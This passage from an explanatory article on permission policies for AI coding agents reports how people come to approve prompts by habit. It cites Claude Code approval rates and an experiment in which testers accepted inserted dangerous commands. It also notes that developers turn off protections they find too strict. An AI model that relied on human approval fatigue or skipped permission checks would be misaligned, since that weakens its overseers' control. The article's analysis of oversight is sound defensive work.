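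Requirements also change. AutoCedar records which sentence each rule came from. If the musician decides that only the producer of this particular album may download its tracks, the reviewer has to approve only the new meaning of the sentence behind the download rule. The solver then checks the whole policy again, in case the change has affected something else. AutoCedar can currently resume work only on the original document, so the musician would have to enter the change as a correction to that text.

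Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may respond to policies that are too strict by turning the protection off. Something similar happens in Claude Code, where Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. An organisation that regularly measures wrongful refusals has a chance to fix an overly strict rule before staff find a way round it.

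### Approval by habit

Sending uncertain calls to a person seems to make policy mistakes less serious, but people get used to approving. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts and calls the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue". A later figure, from August 2026, is 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates alone don't show that users were careless.

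More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for auto mode, and testers working on someone else's project had less to lose than developers working on their own. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that seeing more prompts makes people less likely to refuse a dangerous one.

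The earlier calculation that reviewing 29 flagged refunds would cut the shop's expected loss from 1,200 to 120 depends on the staff member catching all nine wrongful ones. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, the staff member would catch about one, and the loss would be about 1,050.

Someone who reviews 29 refunds with the evidence in front of them would probably do better than a tester clicking through coding prompts. Users also pay more attention to some decisions than others. They rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single action. The shop could therefore ask staff to approve a whole refund case, with the customer's claim, the returned goods and the amount on one screen, and let the policy allow the routine calls within it. It could also add occasional fake requests to the queue to measure how many its reviewers catch.
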